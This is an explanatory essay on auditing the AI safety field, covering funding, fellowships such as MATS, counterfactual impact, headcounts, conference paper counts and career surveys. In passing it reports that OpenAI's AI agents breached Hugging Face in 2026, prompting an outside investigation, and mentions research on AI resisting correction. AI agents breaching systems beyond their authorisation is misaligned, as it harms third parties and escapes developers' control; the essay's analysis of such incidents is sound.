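# Measuring the health of the AI safety field: what can be audited and what would count as success

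## What it would mean to audit a research field

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, test models for dangerous abilities, and build tools to catch AI agents misbehaving. Others do policy work on laws, standards and international agreements. The field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

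The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ safety researchers. Some governments do too, for example through the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Independent nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR study how AI agents behave and how well developers can control them, and some academics also work on AI safety.

Outside the companies, much of the money comes from philanthropy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are partly guesswork, covers eleven funders. Its table adds up to a little over $500 million for 2025, about $400 million of it from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and more than $1.7 billion expected for 2026. Both totals probably count some money twice, since some of these funders give to one another. The biggest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns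 26% of OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that it plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, though that sum also covers medicine, jobs and community programmes. Public and company money sometimes mix. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that UK AISI's research fund, the Alignment Project, passed £27 million in February 2026 after OpenAI put in $7.5 million.

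Some of this money pays for research directly. The rest pays for infrastructure, meaning the programmes and services that support AI safety work without being that work. People in the field call much of this activity field-building. It comes in several types:

- Fellowships. MATS, which began as a part-time project of Stanford students, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months.
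- Courses. BlueDot Impact teaches the basics of AI safety and has reached more than 7,000 people.
- Careers advice, which 80,000 Hours itself provides.
- Events, such as the alignment workshops that the nonprofit FAR.AI runs for researchers.
- Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team.
- Shared offices. Constellation offers desks and event space to people from many organisations.
- Media. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported on a Silicon Valley nonprofit, close to the AI safety movement, that is paying for coverage of AI.
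- Grantmaking. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors on where to give.

The boundary between research and field-building is blurry. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in funding commitments for both in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A professor who publishes papers and trains a dozen students also does both. Anyone totalling infrastructure spending has to split such budgets by judgement.

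### Checking claims and measuring effects

Auditing something can mean checking published claims against records, as an accountant does with a company's books, or finding out whether the activity works. The first kind of audit doesn't establish whether the activity works, just as approving a drug company's books doesn't establish whether its drugs work.

Much of what AI safety organisations publish can be checked, at least in principle. Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, lets readers look up who gave money to whom. MATS reports in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that it has supported 446 fellows over four years, that they have co-authored more than 150 papers, and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Anyone can look up the papers. Checking the 80% is harder because it requires a list of alumni and a rule for which jobs count, but those are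 clerical problems. Even if all these figures are right, MATS could have changed nobody's career, because its fellows might all have entered the field without it. A programme with very poor records could still have changed dozens of careers.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 AI safety training programmes, checking every figure against the programme's own live web pages. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, could establish what each one claimed and how much support it offered for the claim. But the audit also found that nobody outside the programmes could yet measure their effects, because none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part.

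### From money to impact

Evaluators often describe a programme as a chain. Money pays for an activity, which produces outputs, such as papers or trained people. Outputs lead to outcomes, which are changes in what the people they reach know or do. The last link is impact, which in this field means a change in the risk from AI.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The money in the chain is the part of that grant spent on the investigation, since the grant funds the whole organisation. The activity was the investigation, and the output was a 91-page report that Redwood and METR published on 26 August,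 according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article hostile to both groups. An outcome would be OpenAI or a rival changing how it contains its agents because of the findings. The impact would be a lower chance that a later, more capable agent does irreversible damage.

Another example is one place in the MATS Summer 2026 fellowship. The money pays for a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals, travel and the help of a research manager. (The terms vary by cohort. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists ten weeks, $5,000 a month and a further $8,000 a month for computing.) The activity is twelve weeks of research under a mentor. The outputs are a better-trained researcher and perhaps a paper, though MATS fellows overall have produced only about one paper for every three people. The outcome is whatever the fellow does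 next.

Suppose this fellow takes a job at Redwood, which supplies some of MATS's mentors, and a year later works on an investigation like the one above. For the fellowship to reduce risk through that work, the investigators still have to get their findings right, a company has to act on them, and the action has to lower the risk. The fellowship's impact is therefore subject to all the uncertainties about the research's impact, as well as others of its own.

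MATS depends on other people's choices. For a fellow to end up at Redwood, the fellow has to want the job and Redwood has to offer it. MATS does not fully control who its fellows are, either. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, explained that volunteer mentors decide whom to take, with some help from staff. If a cohort does well, the credit might belong to the teaching, to the mentors' skill at choosing fellows, or to the employers who gave the graduates useful work.

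The effects are also slow to appear. Kidd wrote that the most valuable results, such as new organisations and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so by the time an 18-month follow-up of one cohort is complete, four more will have finished, each designed according to the staff's best judgment at the time. Another commenter, drawing on experience in global health, suggested that effects on careers might take three to five years to measure. Kidd replied that the field may not have that long, since he expects human-level AI within a few years.

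Another problem is that several organisations can truthfully count the same person as a success. Someone might read 80,000 Hours, take a BlueDot course, join a student group and spend a summer at MATS before getting a job in AI safety. Nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot's courses now have full-time AI safety roles, according to 80,000 Hours. If 80% of MATS's 446 fellows do as well, that is another 350 or so. The same guide gives the size of the whole field as "over a thousand" in 2025. The figures come from different dates, and "over a thousand" could mean well over, but they are hard to reconcile unless many people are counted more than once. Adding up the successes that each programme reports would therefore overstate their combined achievement, perhaps several times over.

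A few graduates may also account for most of the value. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said that their rough impression was that a typical group of 15 is mostly for the sake of the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Another commenter wondered whether one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute half of the total. If one participant in 60 is like that, more than three quarters of 15-person cohorts will contain no such person. Even with accurate measurements, an evaluator who looked at one of those cohorts would most likely conclude that the programme achieved little, while one who looked at a cohort that did include such a person would conclude that it was extraordinary.

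Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS fellow, runs Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". If he is right, that one outcome may matter more than the next hundred placements. But this is one founder's opinion about what would have happened otherwise, and it appears in a MATS recruitment advertisement.

### How much easier is research to judge?

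Research is easier to audit than infrastructure at the output stage, though it would be unfair to conclude that research is measurable and infrastructure is not. Anyone can read a paper, look for mistakes, or rerun the experiment without permission. Outsiders can't check a fellowship place in the same way, because the people who could say most about what a fellow would have done otherwise are the fellow and perhaps the programme's selectors, who have files on similar applicants they rejected.

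The advantage shrinks further along the chain. If other researchers confirmed every finding in the Redwood and METR report, that would show that the report is accurate, but not that anyone changed anything because of it or that the change made a catastrophe less likely. It also wouldn't show that OpenAI's own staff would have missed the same problems, so the question of what would have happened anyway applies to research too.

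Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best illustration that even a complete knowledge of the quality of papers may not show whether their impact was positive. The method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers have tested, reproduced and built on it for years, and there is little doubt that it makes models more helpful. Yet Kidd points out that people in the field still seriously disagree about whether it has been good or bad for AI safety.

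A paper's quality is much easier to judge than a fellowship's, but the effect of either on AI risk cannot be observed. A funder who compares the two by their visible outputs will tend to favour research, whether or not it does more good.

### A worked example

Suppose a fellowship accepts 20 of its 200 applicants, and two years later 16 of the 20 work in AI safety. The programme advertises an 80% placement rate. Of the 180 applicants it turned down, 36 (20%) also work in the field. At that rate, only 4 of the 20 fellows would be working in the field without the fellowship, so it seems to have added 12 people.

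But the selectors chose those 20 people because they looked like the strongest and keenest. Suppose 11 of them would have ended up in AI safety even without the fellowship. This outcome without the programme is called the counterfactual. The fellowship therefore added 16 minus 11, or 5, careers. The other 7 of the apparent 12 are a selection effect, a difference that comes from who got in rather than from what the programme did for them.

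A claim-checker with good records could confirm the 16 and the 36, but no record contains the 11, and the answer depends entirely on it. The fellowship would have added one career if that number were 15, and the naive comparison would have been right if it were 4.

Even 5 could be too low or too high. If the fellowship led each of the 11 to start work six months sooner, it added five and a half years of work that a count of careers leaves out. Kidd describes this kind of acceleration as MATS's main goal. But if employers would have filled those 5 jobs with people just as good, the field has gained much less than 5 careers.

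"Works in AI safety" is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something one wants to know but cannot observe. By this measure, a researcher who prevents a disaster counts the same as one whose work goes nowhere or makes matters worse. Funders use proxies too. In *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives*, Hazell (2025) described being surprised, after two years as a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, by how great the return on such programmes looked. Part of the case was a graph of rapid growth in applications to fellowships, a pattern that Hazell's colleagues saw often. Applications are good evidence that people want places, but only very indirect evidence of what fellows go on to do.

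The real figures raise the same difficulties. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters reads this as a warning about selection, because people that motivated would probably have got into the field somehow. There is something to this, but the answer could also mean that the programme offers them something worth more than the money. Most alumni in the same survey rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme. The 30% figure shows that MATS attracts committed people, but not how many of them needed MATS to get into the field.

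For BlueDot, 80,000 Hours attempts the counterfactual sum directly. It takes the nearly 1,000 former students with full-time AI safety roles, supposes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join the field, and gets the equivalent of nearly 100 careers from a staff of seven. The 1,000 is a count and the 10% is an assumption. Put in 1% and the answer is 10 careers; put in 40% and it is 400. 80,000 Hours chose 10% as a deliberately modest figure, and it may well be modest, but nothing in the calculation tests it. (A footnote in the guide does mention other complications, such as alumni who later leave and the contributions of course facilitators who are not on BlueDot's staff.)

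### What would success look like?

All of this assumes that someone has said what field-building is supposed to achieve. Peter Slattery, then exploring a career in the area, made one of the few explicit attempts, setting out a framework in a series of forum posts between November 2022 and March 2023. Slattery calls it "movement building", and the opening post, *The AI safety community has four main work groups* (2022), separates it from strategy, governance and technical work. On this view, movement builders resemble a company's recruitment and operations team. They find people and solve problems that get in the way of the work, but they do not decide what the field should aim for.

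The second post's condition for success is that the AI safety community is satisfied that everyone with a comparative advantage in AI safety is working on it as efficiently as possible. (Someone has a comparative advantage in AI safety if, relative to other people, their skills do more good there than elsewhere.) Slattery breaks progress towards this into three factors. Contributors are people who make positive contributions to AI safety. Contributions are what they put in, such as hours of work and how well they perform. Coordination is how well people understand one another's work and fit their own to it.

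Slattery suggests measures for each factor. Contributors could be measured by counting the people in particular roles and the people who could fill them. Measures of contributions include hours worked, performance assessments, publications and new organisations. To assess coordination, an audit could ask leaders whether they are happy with the level of collaboration, or test whether researchers know the main research agendas. Slattery also describes what failure would look like. For example, a survey might find that researchers produce only 75% of what they could in an hour because they lack computing resources or have poor mental health.

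These are sensible things to measure, and most of them can be measured, but the success condition is much harder to observe. "Everyone with a comparative advantage" includes people who have never heard of AI safety, and there is no list of them. In *A proposed approach for AI safety movement building* (2023), Slattery argues that the vast majority of people who could work on AI safety do not understand the main arguments or know what opportunities there are. If so, any survey of the field would miss most of these people. Checking "as efficiently as possible" would require comparing the present with an ideal arrangement that nobody has seen. One could at least ask the community whether it is satisfied, but its judgment could be wrong.

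The definition of a contributor is also hard to apply, because it covers only people who make *positive* contributions. To count them properly, one would already need to know whose work reduces the risk. In practice, anyone using the framework would count everybody with a suitable job title, which brings back the proxy from the worked example.

Yonatan Cale raised a version of this objection in March 2023 in response to *Please help me sense-check my assumptions* (Slattery, 2023), which offered small rewards for criticism. Cale argued that field-building accidentally becomes harmful when it pursues a target like "increased contributors" without a good account of how more people would reduce risk. The number of contributors goes up, but the new people speed up the development of dangerous AI. Slattery proposed asking credible experts which kinds of field-building help. Cale asked how to choose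 them, since some of the people who seem most expert might be making things worse and would naturally say they needed more staff.

Slattery answered that they might be people who had published a safety paper, received funding for AI work or worked at a relevant organisation. This would work for drawing a survey sample, but it selects people with standing in the field, and they are the people Cale was worried about. Slattery accepted that a shared vocabulary would not separate good field-building from bad, but thought it worth having because people could hardly argue about which was which without one. The original framework includes a similar caveat that more people, working harder and better coordinated, will reduce the risk only if the field's strategies are good, which the three factors do not measure.

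## Counts of people, organisations and papers

The number of contributors is the easiest of Slattery's three factors to measure. The most detailed public count, from September 2025, put the field at the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same compiler had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers in 2022, so on these figures the field nearly tripled in three years.

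### How the headcount works

The compiler first looked for organisations. Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, suggested candidates, and the compiler visited their websites. The compiler then made an intuitive guess at the number of staff in each organisation, based on its team page, LinkedIn and its recent research. The original lists had 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, ranging from UK AISI, with 75 FTEs across the two lists, to researchers working alone.

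Small errors hardly matter at this scale. One organisation appeared twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The totals in a later version of the list were 604 and 500.

The growth figures are less reliable because the compiler assumed, for past years, that every organisation had always had as many staff as it has now. The data therefore list Google DeepMind with 30 technical safety researchers in every year since 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the data.

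Running the original list back to 2022 on the same assumption gives about 400 technical FTEs, whereas the compiler estimated 300 at the time. The first figure is probably too high because organisations grow after their founding, and the second is probably too low because the 2022 list left out organisations that already existed. So technical staff grew by between 50% and 100% over the three years.

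Another reader noticed that the revisions to earlier years had all been upward. The reader reasoned that if the 2025 figure is wrong in the same way, the true technical total was 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200.

### Who counts as working on AI safety?

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, objected that the list really counts people who work at AI safety organisations, and the compiler agreed. The list includes some university research groups, but the researcher said that a lot of academic safety work happens in places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and that many Chinese groups were missing too. The list also gave the researcher's own centre 10 full-time equivalents when the centre had about 18.

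The list also overcounts in places. It gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of its work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. MATS and Constellation account for 38 of the technical FTEs, though both mostly provide infrastructure. Anyone comparing the number of researchers with the number of support staff would have to reclassify the list's entries.

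The biggest gap may be inside the AI companies. The original lists have 105 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together, and none at Elon Musk's xAI. In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg columnist describes asking Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for safety staff at these four companies. Glass.ai found 373, out of more than 11,000 employees. It counted broadly, including temporary fellows and people who hunt for bugs in return for rewards. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called the estimates too low, but declined to supply their own. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, so no count of its specialists, which Glass.ai put at 119, could capture it.

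That may be true, but it makes the claim impossible to check from outside. Replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the field's total to nearly 1,400.

Wider definitions change the total much more. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was confident that the people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) number in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands, but he based this on his knowledge of the organisations, not a count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in a study of co-authorship titled *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 9,634 people whose relevant conference papers from 2020 to 2025 were purely about safety, broadly defined. Only 1,233 had written more than one such paper. The other 87% presumably include many students who moved on and researchers who worked on the subject only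 once.

A narrower count includes only people working directly on alignment. *PSA*, a forum post about the alignment of superintelligent AI, classes much of the field's work as indirect, including capability evaluations, policy and control (ways to stop a model doing harm even if it tries to). By that classification, almost nobody works directly on the problem. In a reply, a researcher who included work on today's models estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment research.

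All of these figures could be right, because they count different things. An auditor could reasonably use any of the definitions as long as it stayed the same each year, because the trend would then be meaningful even if the level were arbitrary. The comparison between 2022 and 2025 doesn't use quite the same definition for both years.

Anyone counting the field in 2026 would also have to decide how to count trainees. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from Constellation and Kairos, which supports university groups, that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. If each trains full time for three months, they add up to 500 FTEs, nearly half the size of the whole field in 2025.

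### Safety papers at the main conferences

Papers are easier to count than people, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. It examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found no safety paper that named Black communities. Its data also give the best recent picture of the field's published output.

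A language model first read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The model counted borderline papers as safety, and this stage produced 3,172 safety papers. Another version of the model, given longer instructions, then reread those papers and removed nearly a third because safety was only a minor topic in them, leaving 2,182.

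The number of safety papers accepted at the conferences rose from 34 (0.5% of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. The total number of accepted papers nearly tripled over this period, so safety papers rose 38-fold in number but 13-fold as a share of the total. Their number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580.

To test the labels, Silva had a model from a different family repeat the work on samples. The two models agreed on which papers to keep 98% of the time at the first stage and 85% at the second. Most papers pass the second stage, so the models would often agree there by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the paper's two authors then reviewed 131 disagreements over the main labels and sided with the study's label in 96 of them. A human checked only the cases where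 the models disagreed, so any mistake that both models made would have gone uncorrected.

Another project, covering the three largest machine learning conferences, found a similar share for 2025 (6.1%) and 8.3% for the two that had published their 2026 papers. It used almost the same four classes and a model from the same family, so the agreement is not strong confirmation. The project also counted safety papers with a visible link to a known AI safety organisation, training programme or funder, and found five of nine in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026. These counts are minimums because acknowledgements are easy to miss, but most of the growth seems to have come from researchers outside the dedicated field.

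A funder who cited the rise in safety papers as a return on infrastructure such as fellowships and grants would be claiming credit for many papers that its funding may not have influenced. Some of the outside researchers may have taken a course or read a blog post that their papers don't acknowledge, but commercial interest in chatbots that behave well could equally explain most of the rise.

### What the papers contain

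Silva also recorded what kind of evidence each paper used. About 94% of safety papers used automated metrics, which are scores a program can calculate, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. About 38% examined the internal workings of models and 21% designed attacks on them. Only about 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on systems in real use, and 0.4% audited a system. Ethics papers used each of the last three kinds of evidence at least six times as often.

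Three topics made up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming and deception, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva concludes that almost none of the peer-reviewed work addresses the catastrophic risks on which the field bases its public case.

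That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. First, Silva assigns each paper one main topic, so a paper that uses interpretability to detect deception may well be counted under interpretability. The other project, which covered different conferences and years, put 101 papers under the same four headings. Second, much of this work never goes to a conference. Redwood and METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, for example, would not appear in any of these counts.

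Counts of papers can miss research that is not formally published. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early attempt to count the literature by keyword, noted that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only in preprints, blog posts and the comments beneath them. It also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its research. In a count of papers, that decision would have looked like a fall in output.

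### How the definition changes the count

Silva's definition is deliberately narrow because it follows the one AI companies use to decide which risks require action. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a much wider definition in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They think that tying safety to human extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and that AI safety belongs with older kinds of safety engineering, such as aircraft safety.

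One review of AI safety research began with a November 2023 search of two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Papers found by following references from 11 influential ones brought the total to 2,783 candidates. The review kept those that stated a need for safe AI and had some relevance beyond a single application. The most common risk in these papers was "noise and outliers", such as mislabelled training data. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which covers AI systems that resist correction or rewrite their own code.

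The broadest count is in *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal side effects, which covers a large part of ordinary engineering.

| Count | What qualifies | Where and when | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
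| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Research motivated by a need for safe AI | Two databases up to November 2023, plus references | 383 |
| Silva | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Roytburg and Miller | Safety in a broad sense, including robustness | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025, without two of the largest for 2025 | 2,874 |
| ETO | Systems working as intended in real conditions | Articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |

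The first row has the smallest number despite its wide definition because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were selecting papers to read closely, not measuring the size of the field. The counts in the two middle rows are similar but mostly cover different papers. Silva matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Silva's first-stage model classified only 27% of them as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

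The wide definition is reasonable if the question is how much research makes AI safer in any sense. But the organisations in this audit mostly exist to prevent catastrophes, so the narrow count is more relevant to them. The wide count includes progress on mislabelled training data, for example, which it would be odd to credit to a fellowship programme.

### Safety labels and capabilities

The "safety" label attracts money and goodwill, so people will also apply it to work that only loosely fits. Some research presented as safety mainly makes models more capable, which critics call "safetywashing". Suppose a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) measures how truthfully models answer questions. Larger models have learned more facts, so they score better even if nobody has tried to make them honest. A company could then report progress on safety by training a bigger model.

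Ren and colleagues, in a 2024 study that Silva cites, tested for this by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, scores rose with general ability. Such benchmarks may still have value, since a more knowledgeable model may really be safer in some uses. But if ordinary commercial development would have produced the improvement anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it added very little.

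Even a highly cited safety paper may not have improved safety overall. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose examples of influential safety research, and one example is a paper on training language models to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People in the field still dispute RLHF's overall effect on safety.

Classifying papers by their abstracts cannot settle such cases, because the result depends on how researchers present their work. Classifying them by title is even weaker. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title alone. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The write-up acknowledges that Anthropic may just have started publishing more about its products, and that the method counts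 every publication equally, whether it took a week or a year.

### What papers and citations reveal about quality

The main machine learning conferences reject most submissions, and their reviewers look for sound methods and new results, not whether a result makes a catastrophe less likely. A rise in accepted papers is therefore decent evidence that more people are doing competent research with "safety" in its aims, but much weaker evidence that the field is getting better at preventing catastrophe.

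Citations measure how much attention papers get from other researchers, whether those researchers build on the work or criticise it. By ETO's count, the average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. A few very famous papers can skew such averages. The biggest producers in ETO's data are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose papers would probably attract attention on any subject. Comparing safety papers with other papers from the same institutions and years would be more informative.

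### When a field grows and gets worse

A hypothetical field has 90 experienced researchers and 360 junior ones. Each experienced researcher spends eight hours a week supervising, so each junior gets two hours. With that much help, half of the juniors complete a sound piece of research in a year, or 180 pieces in total.

Three years later the field has doubled, from 450 people to 900. Training someone to lead research takes longer than recruiting a beginner, so there are now 100 experienced researchers and 800 juniors. Each junior gets one hour of supervision a week. More of them choose questions that someone has already answered, or misread their results, and only a fifth of them, 160, complete a sound piece of research. That is fewer than when the field was half the size. The other 640 projects fail or are faulty, and other people will waste time reading some of them.

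Measured by headcount, this would be growth of 100%. The number of papers might well rise too, if reviewers accepted enough of the faulty ones.

The result depends on how quickly the success rate falls as each junior gets less supervision. If more than 22.5% of the juniors still succeeded, the larger field would have more successes in total. The bad years might also be worth it, because some of the 800 juniors will later run their own teams. But if most of them leave after a discouraging year, the field will have gone through the bad years without gaining experienced researchers.

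The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few experienced managers, where experienced staff sometimes have to manage when they would be more useful in other work. The 2,000 research fellows of 2026 all need mentors, who are already scarce. A headcount that separated senior from junior staff would be much more useful than the current one, which gives a single number for each organisation.

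### When AI systems do more of the research

Counting people is a reasonable way to estimate research capacity if each person can do roughly the same amount of work from year to year. AI systems are making that less true, including in studies of the field itself. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,783 papers to screen, while Silva used models to screen 69,290. At two minutes per abstract, one person would have needed about 2,300 hours to screen that many, well over a year of full-time work, and headcounts don't include the work the models did.

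An organisation with four researchers who direct AI agents day and night may well run more experiments than one with ten who write their own code, even though the larger one has two and a half times as many FTEs. To compare them, one would need to know how much each spends on computing and how well its staff use it. This spending is already large compared with the cost of people. MATS's autumn 2026 fellows, for example, get more money for computing than for living expenses.

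*PSA* notes that many people are trying to align current and next-generation models so that those models can help align later ones. If the plan works, AI systems will do most of the research, and the number of FTEs will mainly measure how many people are available to direct and check those systems.

The number of experienced researchers would still be worth knowing if AI agents did much of the research. Agents that produce ten times as many results create ten times as much to check, and the people best able to check it are the experienced researchers who are also supposed to supervise juniors. Paper counts will probably become less reliable measures than headcounts, since an agent that can draft a passable paper in an afternoon can raise them with almost no human effort.

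## Surveys of participants and of people already in the field

Counts of people and papers show how big the field is, but not what brought people into it. Surveys are the obvious way to find that out. Funders have mostly asked people who already work in the field, or seem likely to, what influenced their careers. These surveys miss people who met the same influences but went on to do something else. Training programmes have asked their own graduates what they are doing now. Those surveys can include graduates who went into other work, if they reply, but they miss people who joined the field without the programme.

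### Asking people in the field

Coefficient Giving ran a survey in 2020, under its old name, and a similar one in 2023. The 2020 survey covered work on threats to humanity's long-term future, mainly advanced AI, biological weapons and pandemics, and efforts to recruit more people to that work.

Open Philanthropy's survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each area to name people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and whose promise had become clear since mid-2017. As a rough test, the adviser should think it worse for that person to be barred from the field than for the adviser's second-favourite organisation to lose a $150,000 donation. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200 and received 217 replies, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours. Advisers then put a number on the expected value of each respondent's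 career, so that helping someone very promising counted for more. Open Philanthropy stresses that these numbers are guesses and keeps them private.

Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the team had thought a few recruitment efforts might have more than 100 times the impact of the rest, but the answers suggested a much flatter spread. On one measure, organisations got about 40% of the credit, conversations with particular people 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%. Groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) got between 40% and 55% of all the credit that went to local groups.

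The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including employees of AI companies, staff of AI safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. They were asked to list the four most important influences on their career, without a set of options to choose from. Some wrote "my partner" or "inherent curiosity", but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), then 80,000 Hours (20%). Twelve percent named the conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of AI.

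Leaving the question open was a good choice, because a list of organisations would have reminded people of programmes they had half forgotten. But respondents knew who was asking, and many of them worked in a field that depends heavily on Coefficient Giving's money. The sampling is a bigger worry, because in 2020 advisers recommended people they knew, and they were presumably more likely to know people who had been to the same groups and conferences. A researcher who became interested in AI safety independently, by reading technical papers, had less chance of an invitation. Open Philanthropy noticed that the few people who didn't reply seemed to be on the fringes of its social network. If the invitations also favoured people closer to that network, the survey would overstate how many people came in through the community's own programmes.

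Rose warns that the 2020 survey is "primarily data about success stories". Suppose, for illustration, that 1,600 students are equally interested in AI risk. Of these, 400 join a university group and 1,200 don't, and 10% of each set enter the field. Of the 160 people who enter, 40 (25%) came through a group. All 40 might sincerely list the group among their top four influences, even though the groups made no difference to how many people entered the field.

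Now suppose there were 12,000 equally interested students outside the groups, and only 1% of them joined the field. That again makes 120 people from outside and 40 from the groups, so 25% of the people in a survey of the field would again have come from the groups. But this time, group members were ten times as likely to join as the other students. The survey can't distinguish the two situations because it doesn't include the students who never joined the field.

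People's accounts of their own lives add something to these numbers. Coefficient Giving has also collected career histories from nine people whose work one of its staff considers important. One of them, Max Nadeau, decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he didn't know that anyone was working on its risks. At college, he went through a contact to a small retreat in California, where someone offered him a teaching post on Redwood's machine learning course if he could learn the material in three weeks. He had expected to be in the area for three days but stayed for six weeks. He later interned at Redwood and now works at Coefficient Giving.

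This strongly suggests that the retreat had some effect. But someone who had already realized at school that the subject mattered might well have entered the field another way, perhaps a year or two later. All nine people in the collection succeeded, so it has no example of someone who went to a similar retreat, enjoyed it and chose a different career.

### The multiplier argument

Coefficient Giving uses these surveys to support a general case for field-building, which it calls capacity-building. Its capacity-building team has 11 staff, a third of its grantmakers on AI risk, and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. One member of the team, who had previously split their time between technical and capacity-building grants, moved to it full-time in the belief that it was several times more impactful. (Technical grants look better to them now than they did in 2021, but they still consider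 capacity-building badly underrated.)

The argument begins with a researcher who can spend some time either doing research or persuading an equally talented friend to do research for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, the researcher has nearly doubled their lifetime contribution.

To see what this requires, suppose that a year of recruiting brings in *n* people who would otherwise never have joined. Each of them does *L* years of useful work, and each year of it is worth *q* times a year of the recruiter's own. Recruiting beats research if

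*n* × *q* × *L* > 1.

If recruits are as good as the recruiter and work for 20 years, the recruiter breaks even with one new recruit every 20 years. Even if nine in ten apparent recruits would have joined anyway, the recruiter needs only one apparent recruit every two years. But if AI systems will make the new researchers redundant in three years, the number needed rises to more than three apparent recruits a year.

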